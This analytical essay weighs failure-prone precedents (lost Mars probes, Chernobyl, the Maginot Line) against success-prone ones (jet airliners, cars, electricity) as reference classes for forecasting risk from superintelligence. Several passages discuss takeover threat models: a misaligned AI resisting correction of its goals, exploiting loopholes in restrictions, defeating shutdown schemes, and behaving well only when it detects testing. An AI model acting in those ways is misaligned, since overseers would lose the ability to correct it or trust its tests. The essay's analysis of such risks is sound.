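# Failure-prone and success-prone engineering precedents as reference classes for AI risk

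## How a choice of precedent sets the expected outcome

Many AI researchers expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at almost every mental task. The safety of such a system is hard to judge in advance because it has no track record, so people who argue about the danger reason from the track records of older technologies such as rockets, nuclear reactors, airliners and cars. Planners and insurers routinely reason from past cases too. But older engineering includes many disasters and many successes, and a writer who starts from the disasters will usually reach a gloomier forecast than one who starts from the successes.

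Arguments about AI risk draw mainly on two kinds of engineering precedent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about AI, reasons in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) from failure-prone precedents such as space probes, where early or single attempts often failed. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, reasoned in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* (2023) from success-prone precedents such as jet airliners, which became safe enough for general use.

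The two men disagree about the default outcome, meaning what happens if developers put in the effort that is now usual and nobody adds special measures. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong described the pessimistic position as holding that the lack of a second chance is enough by itself to put the probability of doom above 80% "on current trajectory". Someone can reject that figure and still think that AI would be dangerous if developers became careless, or that a much larger effort than anyone is now making could make it safe.

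### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken seven to ten years. His own written estimate had been as optimistic as the others. The book took eight more years, and no school ever used it.

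The story comes from Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’*, and it supplies most of the vocabulary for the AI dispute. The team first took the inside view, reasoning from the details of its own case, here the chapters already written and the pace so far. Fox's answer gave them the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The reference class is the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses. The base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question, here 40% for failing to finish. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor and adjusts it for what is known about the particular case. Fox rated the team slightly below average, so its prospects were a little worse than the base rate implied.

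In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described people's strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They held that forecasts anchored on plans and scenarios are too optimistic. This is a fair warning against dismissing every precedent on the ground that AI is unlike anything before it.

Kahneman was careful not to overstate what the textbook project proved. He called the close match between Fox's figures and the eventual delay "surely a fluke", and said the outside view finds the right ballpark only "if the reference class is properly chosen". Nobody on his team disputed the class, since teams writing a curriculum from scratch were plainly the right comparison, and Fox happened to know several of them. Superintelligence has no such agreed comparison, and most of the argument about it is over which class to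 use.

### The reference class problem

An invented example shows how much the choice of precedent can matter. An agency has files on 100 finished engineering projects, of which 16 failed. Twenty were the first of their kind, and 12 of those failed. The other 80 repeated an established design, and 4 of those failed. The agency wants to know how likely its next project is to fail.

| How the agency describes the new project | Past cases | Failures | Base rate |
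|---|---|---|---|
| An engineering project | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| The first of its kind | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| A repeat of an established design | 80 | 4 | 5% |

All three rates are correct. Two officials can agree on every entry in the files and still expect different outcomes. One who calls the project "a new kind of machine" will expect failure, while one who calls it "the next version of what we already build" will hardly worry.

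Anyone who uses the overall rate of 16% as a compromise is in effect assuming that the new project is no more likely to be a first than a file pulled at random from the cabinet. Let *p* be the chance that the project belongs with the firsts. If it must be either a first or a repeat, its chance of failure is 0.60*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), or 0.05 + 0.55*p*, which equals 16% when *p* is 0.2. Failure is the more likely outcome only if *p* exceeds about 0.82.

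With only 20 firsts, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 60% runs from roughly 39% to 78%. The interval for the repeats runs from about 2% to 12%. A hundred times as many projects would narrow both ranges to within one or two percentage points on either side, but the agency would still have to decide which one applied.

Using the narrowest class that fits the new project is an obvious remedy, but it works only while that class contains past cases. The 60% failure rate for first-of-a-kind projects takes account of novelty, which the 16% rate for all engineering projects leaves out. But suppose that veteran teams ran 40 of the 80 repeat projects, that only one of those 40 failed (2.5%), and that veterans have never attempted a first. If a veteran team is going to run a new first-of-a-kind project, that project belongs to one class with a 60% failure rate and another with a 2.5% rate,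 and no past project belongs to both. Each added detail makes the remaining cases more like the new project but reduces their number.

This is the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone do not determine which class to use. Philosophers have usually treated the problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in which an outcome occurs. Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the rival theories also face variants of it, including subjectivism, the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who presents the 60% as a personal judgment therefore still faces the problem.

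How much the choice of precedent changes an estimate depends on the subject. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of an insurer estimating a driver's risk of an accident. The insurer might get answers that differ by 20% depending on the past data chosen, which is good enough for the insurance business. Political events are harder to estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but the event could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

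Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction from AI so far removed from such cases that it has no reference class, though they add that this is a difference of degree. They argue that none of the usual candidates, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, bears on whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. This is a strong objection to taking a probability of extinction directly from a table of past projects. It is a weaker objection to using precedents for narrower questions, such as how often a complex machine works the first time anyone uses it under real conditions.

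Even in a well-chosen reference class, the base rate reflects the effort that people put into the cases behind it. Yudkowsky credits NASA with far more caution and preparation than any AI company, and LeCun attributed the safety of airliners to decades of fine tuning and careful engineering. Neither record directly measures the default outcome for AI, which depends on the effort that AI developers now usually make. Anyone who applies a rate from either field to AI has to correct for the difference in effort. That correction is a judgment about AI companies, and the old records provide no evidence for it.

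### Three uses of a precedent

Writers use precedents in at least three ways, and each needs different support. Someone who mentions a lost space probe, for example, may not be offering a base rate.

The least demanding use of a precedent is to illustrate that something can happen. One counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that a machine which accepts software updates can always be repaired remotely, and NASA provided one when it lost contact with the Viking 1 lander through a faulty update. It does not matter how the example was found or how many landers updated safely. Airliners likewise disprove the belief that a machine with many ways to explode can never become routine. Neither example shows how often such outcomes occur. Narayanan and Kapoor accept precedents in roughly this role, as a source of qualitative insight.

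A precedent can also be treated as one member of a class with a base rate, but this is a claim about frequency and takes far more work to support. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that collects such comparisons, warns that anyone who uses analogies to establish a base rate must cover the whole reference class, not just the favourable examples. A forecaster who counts the probes that NASA lost must also count the ones that arrived, and one who counts the airliners now flying must also count the designs that airlines gave up.

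The remaining use is the comparison "from the stronger case", which lawyers call an argument *a fortiori*. In the AI debate, the argument is that skilled engineers failed at this easier task, so a harder one will go worse. Luís Duarte D'almeida, in *Arguing a fortiori*, observed that people who argue this way typically leave necessary assumptions unstated. A seminar notice from the Political Theory Research Group (2016) at Edinburgh gives an example from the same work: a man refuses cider, so he will certainly refuse whisky. That follows if he objects to alcohol, but not if he merely dislikes apples.

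According to *A fortiori, “for a stronger reason”*, an entry in an online dictionary of argumentation, an a fortiori argument also requires that both cases belong to one category and can be ranked within it. Yudkowsky offers such a ranking by comparing AI with NASA's Mars Observer probe. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and tested what they could on the ground, but they still lost the probe. Yudkowsky argues that moving from AI that cannot kill everyone to AI that can changes the conditions far more than moving from a test chamber to space did, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA's engineers understood theirs. A critic may accept all of that and still ask whether the probe failed for a reason that carries over to AI.

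The comparison from the stronger case also depends on a base rate, that of the easier task. If the chance of failure rises with difficulty, showing that a new task is harder than an old one proves only that the new task is at least as likely to fail. In the agency's files, a project harder than the typical first project has at least a 60% chance of failing. A project known only to be harder than the typical repeat project has at least a 5% chance, a bound too low to be of much use. A forecast of failure requires evidence that skilled engineers fail often, and one famous loss shows only that they sometimes do.

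Readers of the same essay can disagree about how it uses its precedents. One LessWrong commenter took Yudkowsky's historical cases to show that a problem can be very hard even when it has many reassuring features, and objected that this claim was much weaker than the one Yudkowsky holds. Another replied that Yudkowsky had argued for the stronger claim elsewhere and meant the essay only to explain why some failures allow no second attempt. On the second reading, the probes are illustrations, and it would be a mistake to attack them as a skewed sample or to cite them as a base rate.

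### What counts as a failure

A base rate of failure depends on what counts as failure, and in this debate the word has at least four meanings: a lost mission, deaths, withdrawal from use, and human extinction. The choice can reverse which of the two families of precedents looks more prone to failure. Space probes look bad if failure means a lost mission, but uncrewed probes look excellent if it means deaths, since the loss of Mars Observer cost NASA $813 million and killed no one. Airliners are the model success if the test is whether people can now fly safely, but TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made flying safe.

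A single machine can be hard to classify too. Viking 1 worked on the surface of Mars for six years before the faulty update. Yudkowsky cites it as a failure in his essay, but a historian of planetary science could reasonably list it as a success.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects reference classes for AI risk that measure different outcomes, including extinctions, malfunctions, fatal malfunctions and the share of resources that a newcomer takes over. The class of product defects alone combines car recalls, drugs withdrawn from the market, meat recalled by weight and the American standard for acceptable cancer risk. Its rates run from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%. Freitas-Groff says that deciding which of these counts as a catastrophe takes "delicate judgment calls".

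If failure means human extinction, every class of past engineering has a failure rate of zero, because humans still exist. That zero is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of 100 projects had carried an independent 3% chance of causing extinction, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them did.

Anyone who argues from lost probes to extinction therefore needs to estimate both the base rate of failure and the chance that a comparable failure in AI would be irretrievable, meaning that no correction or second attempt is possible afterwards. The risk is the product of the two. If 60% of first attempts fail and 10% of those failures are irretrievable, the risk is 6%; if 90% are irretrievable, it is 54%. The record of space probes is evidence mainly about the base rate. Yudkowsky grants that losing Mars Observer was final only for the mission and the people who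 had staked their careers on it, so the case for alarm needs a separate argument that a failed superintelligence would be final for everyone.

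## The case for comparing advanced AI with space probes and reactors

Yudkowsky made that argument at book length with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Its tenth chapter compares controlling superintelligence with launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers against attackers. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve the problem. Steven Adler pointed out in a review that they would expect trial and error to work here, as it did for the pioneers of flight, if people could survive the errors. But they predict disaster for a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods.

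They see the central difficulty as a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its developers from changing its goals. After the gap, it could do both. Developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work the first time they are used after it. The first deployment after the gap is therefore the first critical try. If that AI turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend, it could cause an irreversible failure.

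Slow progress would not remove the gap. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against a critic, notes that the disaster scenario in the book's second part deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much. Yudkowsky has made a similar point about the Mars Observer probe, which travelled at an ordinary, continuous pace and still failed.

### Probes, reactors and attackers

Engineers can open, test and rebuild a space probe until launch, but they cannot touch it afterward. Adler gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because tests on Earth could only approximate the conditions it would meet. But NASA can try again with a few more years' work and some hundreds of millions of dollars, and its engineers have precise methods for steering to places that no craft has visited. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers lack both advantages. They say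 the methods AI companies use to give a system particular goals are like alchemy.

They call the properties that make such projects fail "curses", and a nuclear reactor has several of them. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of those neutrons split further atoms. If each fission causes on average exactly one more, the power stays level. If it causes 1.001 more, the power doubles after about 700 rounds of fission. In uranium fuel, about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge seconds late, which stretches the average round to roughly a tenth of a second. Doubling then takes about a minute, which gives operators time to push in the control rods. Above about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power can double in under a second. The reactor's curses are therefore that the process amplifies itself, that it can happen too fast for operators to respond, and that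 less than 1% separates steady power from a runaway.

Nuclear engineers at least know where that line is. Nobody, as Adler observes, knows at what point an AI system becomes immensely dangerous.

Chernobyl, the obvious reactor to cite, is an awkward example of engineers failing through ignorance. Yudkowsky says its designers had a written theory, worked out from first principles, of why the reactor should not explode, and reactors of that design ran for years before one did. A commenter on his 2026 essay claimed, without giving a source, that at least two people had calculated how such a reactor could explode in the same circumstances in which it later did. The authorities reportedly judged a technical fix too expensive and relied on a rule in the manual, but the control room did not display the quantity operators needed to follow the rule, because a computer in another building calculated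 it. If that account is right, the institution failed to act on knowledge that already existed.

The book also uses Chernobyl in this second way. Its twelfth chapter, quoted by the University of Texas teaching programme Ethics Unwrapped, pairs the reactor with the Titanic as cases in which people minimised a danger and then struggled to believe the disaster was happening. This is relevant to the default outcome for AI because ordinary engineering efforts include this kind of denial. But unlike the speed of a chain reaction, denial is a cause of failure that better managers could in principle remove.

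Computer security adds the problem of rare cases. Ordinary testing covers the inputs that people usually supply, but an attacker searches for one that nobody considered. A program can handle a billion requests correctly and give an attacker control on the next. Space probes do not face an adversary searching for their flaws, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a superintelligence would find similar gaps in whatever restrictions its developers had placed on it.

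### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (4 May 2026), Yudkowsky distinguishes several of these difficulties and illustrates each with a different failure.

Viking 1 illustrates inaccessibility. In November 1982 the lander's battery was wearing out, and controllers sent software to stop it from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update overwrote the code that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive a correction. Engineers tried without success to work out where the antenna was pointing and restore contact.

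Viking 1's builders expected something to go wrong where no technician could reach the lander, so they gave it a radio link for software updates. Yudkowsky compares this link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't make it any lighter, so it will fall if they stop working. Similarly, a fault in the repair system leaves engineers as helpless as if they had never built it, and many faults can't be fixed by a software update.

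This comparison proves less than it seems to, because airliners are also heavy and almost never crash. The risk depends on how often a fault also disables the repair system. Suppose a probe has a 50% chance of developing a serious fault, and its repair system can fix nine faults in ten. The chance of losing the probe is then 5%. If half the faults also disable the repair system, the chance rises to at least 25%. Viking 1 had this kind of fault, since a single update changed the battery code and destroyed the means of correcting it.

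Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a worn battery, would have a motive to prevent its developers from changing its goals, so the fault itself would obstruct repair. Adler argues that a scheme to detect misalignment early and switch the system off before it could escape would also have to work on the first try that matters. Adler is a little torn about this argument and suspects that safeguards of some kind must add robustness, but would not want to rely on them at such stakes.

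Mars Observer illustrates how novel conditions make a system hard to test. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour during the flight, and that the vapours collected in the feed lines in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could have spun the probe in a centrifuge to imitate the launch and tested its systems in a vacuum chamber, but neither test would have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

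Yudkowsky chose the Mars Observer because its engineers had so many advantages. They knew the physics, had run ground tests, had experience from earlier probes, and had spent years thinking about what could go wrong, but this was still the first Mars Observer. He adds that their knowledge is what got the probe so close to success.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explained in a comment on *Irretrievability* that novelty is a matter of degree. His scale runs from the first rocket ever to reach orbit to a space capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely. He places the first critical try with AI fairly far towards the rocket end. The system may have a new architecture or training process, and developers tend to give many possible improvements some basic testing, combine them, test the combination at small scale and then scale it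 up. The system's beliefs may also shift as it works among thousands of copies of itself, which no short test would reveal. Kokotajlo compares the gap between short tests and long use to the difference between running a car for a day in the workshop and running it for ten years in Texas dust and Canadian snow.

The Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began building in 1929, illustrates ruin, meaning a failure so large that there is no second attempt. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give the French time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly, under air cover, and France fell.

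One commenter, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, objected that the Maginot Line forts were meant to push a German attack into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it, and that they succeeded. The defeat was a failure of France's wider plan, but that makes little difference to Yudkowsky's argument, since France could try that plan only once. The example is also milder than what it illustrates. France regained its independence in 1944 because other countries were still fighting, but no ally would be left if a superintelligence killed everyone.

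Critics often reply that developers will get thousands of tries because they will build and correct thousands of AI systems. Yudkowsky regards this as a fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. A new shoe company can try one design after another until it has a good one, but an ordinary founder gets one chance at the company before the money or the staff's patience runs out. Like the shoe company after a failed design, France could lose a skirmish and fight on.

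Another commenter wondered whether "one-shot" adds anything to "extinction", since every extinction is irreversible. The best answer in the thread was that a critical try is an attempt that can itself prevent further attempts. If a mission to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth misses, people can send another while time remains, but launching a misaligned superintelligence could itself prevent another try.

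### What the argument depends on

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. At some point developers will run an AI that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. If that AI is misaligned, nobody will be able to correct it or start again.
3. All earlier tests will have taken place under different conditions, if only because they were safe.
4. Builders can expect a design to work first time under new and harsher conditions only if they understand it well enough to predict what it will do there.
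5. AI developers understand their systems far less well than that.

The conclusion is that failure is the default outcome, but none of the five premises is a failure rate. Yudkowsky even says that space probes built by serious teams succeed "more often than not", which would defeat an argument from their base rate. He uses the probes as a comparison, arguing that if that much knowledge and care still leaves a real chance of failure, a project with much less of both should do worse. A later section covers the counted records of spacecraft and reactors.

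The comparison does not establish how much worse, because it sets only a lower bound, and by Yudkowsky's own account the easier task fails less than half the time. To get from there to near-certain failure, he needs the fifth premise, that developers understand so little. The first three premises are less contentious among people who work on AI safety, and a commenter on the essay was confident that its best-known critics all accept that superintelligence involves a first critical try. They dispute how much developers can learn beforehand from weaker systems, which is discussed in its own section below.

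Yudkowsky supports the fifth premise with a thought experiment about an aerospace engineer. Such an engineer normally starts from an idea that science already implies would work if nothing surprising happened, and uses the field's famous discipline to deal with surprises. Yudkowsky imagines asking the engineer to use the same methods to make a contagious virus that reverses ageing. He argues that the engineer would refuse, because nobody has an adequate theory of what a finished virus would look like, so the methods would have nothing to start from. Yudkowsky holds that biologists understand ageing much better than anyone understands what goes on inside a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. He concludes that a competent engineer would also refuse to build a superintelligence.

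The virus is not a precedent, since nobody has tried to make one. The example appeals to the reader's sense of what is beyond our abilities, so the argument now rests on an inside view of AI. The argument could still be right, but the lost probes can't add much support to it, because someone can accept everything Yudkowsky says about Mars and still think that AI developers understand their systems fairly well.

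Ignorance alone does not make a technology fail either. Yudkowsky mentions 19th-century metallurgists, who could not predict an alloy's crystal structure but mixed, heated and cooled their metals and wrote down which recipes worked. They got usable metal because they lost little when a batch went bad and could make another. NASA understood the physics of Mars Observer but had only one chance. Yudkowsky fears that AI developers will understand their systems as poorly as the metallurgists understood alloys and, like NASA, will have only one chance.

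Having only one try is a much greater handicap for people who do not know what they are doing than for people who do. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for a single attempt. If each attempt has a 95% chance, five attempts make success almost certain, but a single attempt is already 95% likely to succeed.

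Kokotajlo roughly estimates that AI development would succeed about two times in three if it had a single first critical try and the optimism usual in large projects. However, he expects several such tries because each generation of AI will help build the next, and with two independent tries at those odds, the chance that at least one fails is 56%. After accounting for the poor understanding of AI, the companies' secrecy and, above all, the race between them, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies keep to their current plans. His overall estimate of doom is lower because governments might intervene.

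These are one forecaster's guesses, and the total depends on assuming that the tries are independent. If the method that aligns one generation also works on the next, the tries will tend to succeed or fail together, and the total risk will stay closer to one in three. The breakdown is still useful because it shows that even Kokotajlo, one of the more pessimistic participants in this debate, does not think having only one try is enough to make failure likely.

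Jackson Wagner, an engineer who works on navigation satellites, tested a different part of the argument. Yudkowsky had written that a team which thought a radio link for updates made its probe safe would have less than a 10% chance of landing it. Wagner estimated the chance for a clever, well-funded team with no sense of danger. He gave the team 6% to 12% for the rocket stage that sends the probe on its way and 2% to 4% for the lander, and multiplied them to get about 0.3%. All the inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a working engineer credits much of NASA's success to its habit of expecting trouble. In another comment on the same essay, Wagner was relatively hopeful about AI, but he did not reconcile the two views.

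### Single attempts that succeeded

Each side in a war gets one attempt, and one side usually wins. A commenter who mostly shares Yudkowsky's pessimism pointed out that the German plan of 1940 was as much a single attempt as the French one, and it worked. On this view, having only one attempt doesn't mean the problem is hard. To win a war, a country only has to make fewer mistakes than its enemy, while a rocket has to survive heat, vibration, radiation and vacuum whatever anyone else does. The commenter thought the real disagreement was over how hard the problem is, which *Irretrievability* barely discussed.

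Having one round can even help the weaker side. If the stronger player wins each game 70% of the time, the weaker one has a 30% chance in a single game and only about 16% in a best-of-five match. Another participant asked whether a misaligned AI would face the same curse, since it too might get only one attempt at taking over. Someone replied that a person who must win a single game of chess against a baby has no reason to worry. This reply depends on an enormous difference in ability, and the questioner doubted that the first AI to attempt a takeover would have it. But the reply supports the point about war, that the number of attempts matters much less than the difficulty of each.

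Complicated new machines can work the first time. The Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first flight to orbit, in April 1981. The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, had to unfold itself on the way to a destination far beyond the reach of any repair crew. NASA had counted 344 single points of failure, any one of which could have ruined the mission, and none of them did.

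They do not show how often such machines succeed, and the discussion under the essay produced little evidence on that. Wagner reported an estimate from ChatGPT that about 60% of genuinely new upper stages since the 1980s had basically worked on their first flight, but this is very weak evidence.

Yudkowsky thinks serious engineers succeed at projects they can't easily retry mainly because they attempt only what they already have good reason to think possible. The people who built the Webb telescope knew what every latch was for and what would happen if it stuck, and they took more than a decade longer than planned. On this account, Webb succeeded through understanding and patience, and Yudkowsky finds neither in the AI industry. I think this reading of Webb is right, but it also makes Mars Observer less alarming, because the loss of a probe is then weak evidence about a project whose builders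 know much more or much less than NASA did.

### Whether machine learning behaves like rocketry

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, objected in 2023 that machine learning behaves unlike rocketry or computer security, so intuitions from those fields mislead people about AI. Neural networks do have properties that would surprise a rocket engineer. Developers can train two copies of a model further in different ways, average their weights, and often get a model that works as well as either. Averaging the designs of two rocket engines would not produce a working engine. A large network can also often lose a whole layer and get only somewhat worse, while one bad valve can destroy a rocket.

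Another weakness of the comparison with security is that it treats a superintelligence as an attacker from the start, which assumes part of what the argument is supposed to prove. A bank has attackers no matter how well its programmers do their work, but a superintelligence would search for holes in its restrictions only if something had already gone wrong with its goals.

Soares gives an example of failure without an attacker. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, but led them to fast food once they had the technology to make it. A small difference between what people wanted and what was good for them became large as their abilities grew. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way. However, people disagree about whether training shapes an AI's goals as loosely as evolution shaped human appetites.

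Kokotajlo agrees with Pope that AI differs from rocketry, but he points to a difference that makes AI harder. Rockets and cars do not try to work out whether they are being tested. A crash dummy with the mass of a human body is a good stand-in for a passenger because the car behaves the same with either. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that equals 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Many other parts of the program depend on that variable, and no engineer can read the code. Passing any number of tests would reveal little about how the capsule would perform with astronauts aboard. Developers would be in much the same position with an AI that could recognise tests. Yudkowsky makes a similar point by saying that lending someone ten dollars cannot show whether they are fit to look after a billion.

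The robustness of neural networks does not answer this worry, because it is mostly robustness of skill. A network that still writes good code after losing a layer may also keep a bad goal after the same damage. The worry doesn't show that Pope is wrong about rockets, either. If AI is more forgiving than a rocket in some respects and more treacherous in others, the two cannot be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, which an a fortiori argument from rockets to AI requires. Yudkowsky would then have to defend his claim about how little developers understand with evidence from AI itself, without relying on Mars Observer.

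## The case for comparing advanced AI with jet aircraft and cars

LeCun agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, but he is not alarmed, because engineers normally don't know how to make a machine safe before it exists. At a press event in Paris, he said that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Turbojets did not exist then, he said, and they eventually became extremely reliable.

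The English engineer Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930, but he did not run an engine until 1937, and the turbine blades needed alloys that metallurgists had yet to develop. Even Whittle could not have explained in 1930 how airlines would fly jets safely. So if nobody can explain how a future machine will be safe, that is weak evidence that it never will be.

### How refinement works

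Later in 2023 LeCun gave TIME another version of the comparison. He said Yudkowsky was imagining a company that built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests, put a thousand people aboard and hoped for the best. LeCun agreed that this would be stupid, but he thought nobody would develop AI that way. He had already written on Twitter, after OpenAI gave itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment, that nobody "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets. Engineering for reliability, he wrote, is "always a process of continuous & iterative refinement". LeCun thus counts rockets, which Yudkowsky uses as a warning, among his examples of successful engineering.

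The Comet, the first jet airliner, is an example of what refinement can involve. It entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people, and airlines stopped flying the aircraft. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate repeated flights, until the cabin split at the corner of an opening. The manufacturer, de Havilland, had run a similar test on part of a cabin before the crashes, and the metal had held. But engineers had earlier overloaded that section to check its strength, which accidentally made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service. A redesigned Comet opened the first transatlantic jet service in 1958.

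De Havilland did test its jet, but the test missed the fault. This makes LeCun's picture of a reckless company a little too convenient, because careful companies also learn some things only from crashes. It also supports his main point, because the engineers had no theory that let them predict where the cabin would fail, and they still ended up with a safe aircraft.

LeCun expects AI to be as easy to stop as an airliner with a fatigue crack, which its owner can ground. He said in Paris that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He told TIME that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He traced that wish to the hierarchies of social species and gave the orangutan as an example of a clever animal that lacks it. He plans to hard-wire objectives into an AI so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its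 guardrails. He considers writing the guardrails manageable, rather like writing laws for people.

LeCun has kept to this plan. In August 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that the main guardrails should be submission to humans and empathy. At the end of that year he left Meta to start a company that would build AI with a different design from today's language models.

The plan rests on an inside view of AI, so the safety record of jets cannot support it. Clever people often find loopholes in laws, and Yudkowsky fears a superintelligence would do the same with its restrictions. Comparing today's AI with jets in 1930 also depends on LeCun's belief that large language models are an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines. If he is right, the dangerous machine has not been invented yet, and 1930 is a fair date. If superintelligence instead grows out of the language models that companies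 already sell, a better date would be 1952, when the Comet was carrying passengers and nobody knew that its cabin was prone to metal fatigue.

### Why slow adoption might leave time

LeCun's comparison does not explain why AI developers would have enough time for refinement. Kapoor and Narayanan offer an explanation in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Their main precedents are electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they had rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

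Kapoor and Narayanan divide progress into four stages: inventing new methods, developing products, individual people or firms deciding to use them, and diffusion, the spread of that use through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid progress in the laboratory does not necessarily lead to rapid change in society.

They expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testers do not foresee. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already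 prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already noticed.

Self-driving cars are their best example of a safety requirement slowing development. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours to become better at chess than any human, by playing against itself and learning from the results. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which yields better data. But this has taken more than two decades, because developers could not safely expand each round of driving very far beyond the last.

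Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI accidents with nuclear power accidents. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, and many countries saw a backlash that held the nuclear power industry back, because people living near a reactor would bear the harm. Both sides therefore cite reactors, as they do rockets. Yudkowsky and Soares focus on the physics of a chain reaction, while Kapoor and Narayanan focus on the politics of building a reactor near voters.

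This is a strong case that people will have time to correct the ordinary failures of AI products. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, clarifies that the authors' case for safety rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI without first aligning it, rather than on slow diffusion. It argues that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

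The guide also concedes that AI companies can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of users at once, whereas people who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to learn about it while prices fell and connections improved. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people who have access to a capability don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

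In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of AI's economic effects but not of its dangers. They pointed out that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it, so their hopes about misuse depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how resilient societies become. Similarly, a misaligned superintelligence would not need hospitals or factories to adopt it if it could act from inside the company that built it, where engineers can use a new model before anyone else.

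Electricity is also a precedent for only part of the future. Kapoor and Narayanan think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's but no superintelligence, and say they do not know what comes after it. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI can improve itself repeatedly, though in 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near that. Their precedents are therefore much better evidence about the years before a first critical try than about the try itself.

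### Past false alarms

People who defend AI often combine the turbojet argument with a claim that past fears about technology were mistaken. The investor Marc Andreessen made that claim in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which traced the fear of our own inventions to the myth of Prometheus. Fire can burn down cities, he wrote, but it also became a foundation of civilisation. LeCun argued similarly that year in the Munk Debate, a public debate on AI in Toronto. He said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once believed passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. When his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it could design and produce improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers 50 years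 earlier.

In the turbojet argument, engineers removed a real danger. The argument from false alarms is instead about dangers that never existed or were smaller than people feared. According to this argument, people usually exaggerate the dangers of new technologies, and AI is a new technology, so people are probably exaggerating its dangers.

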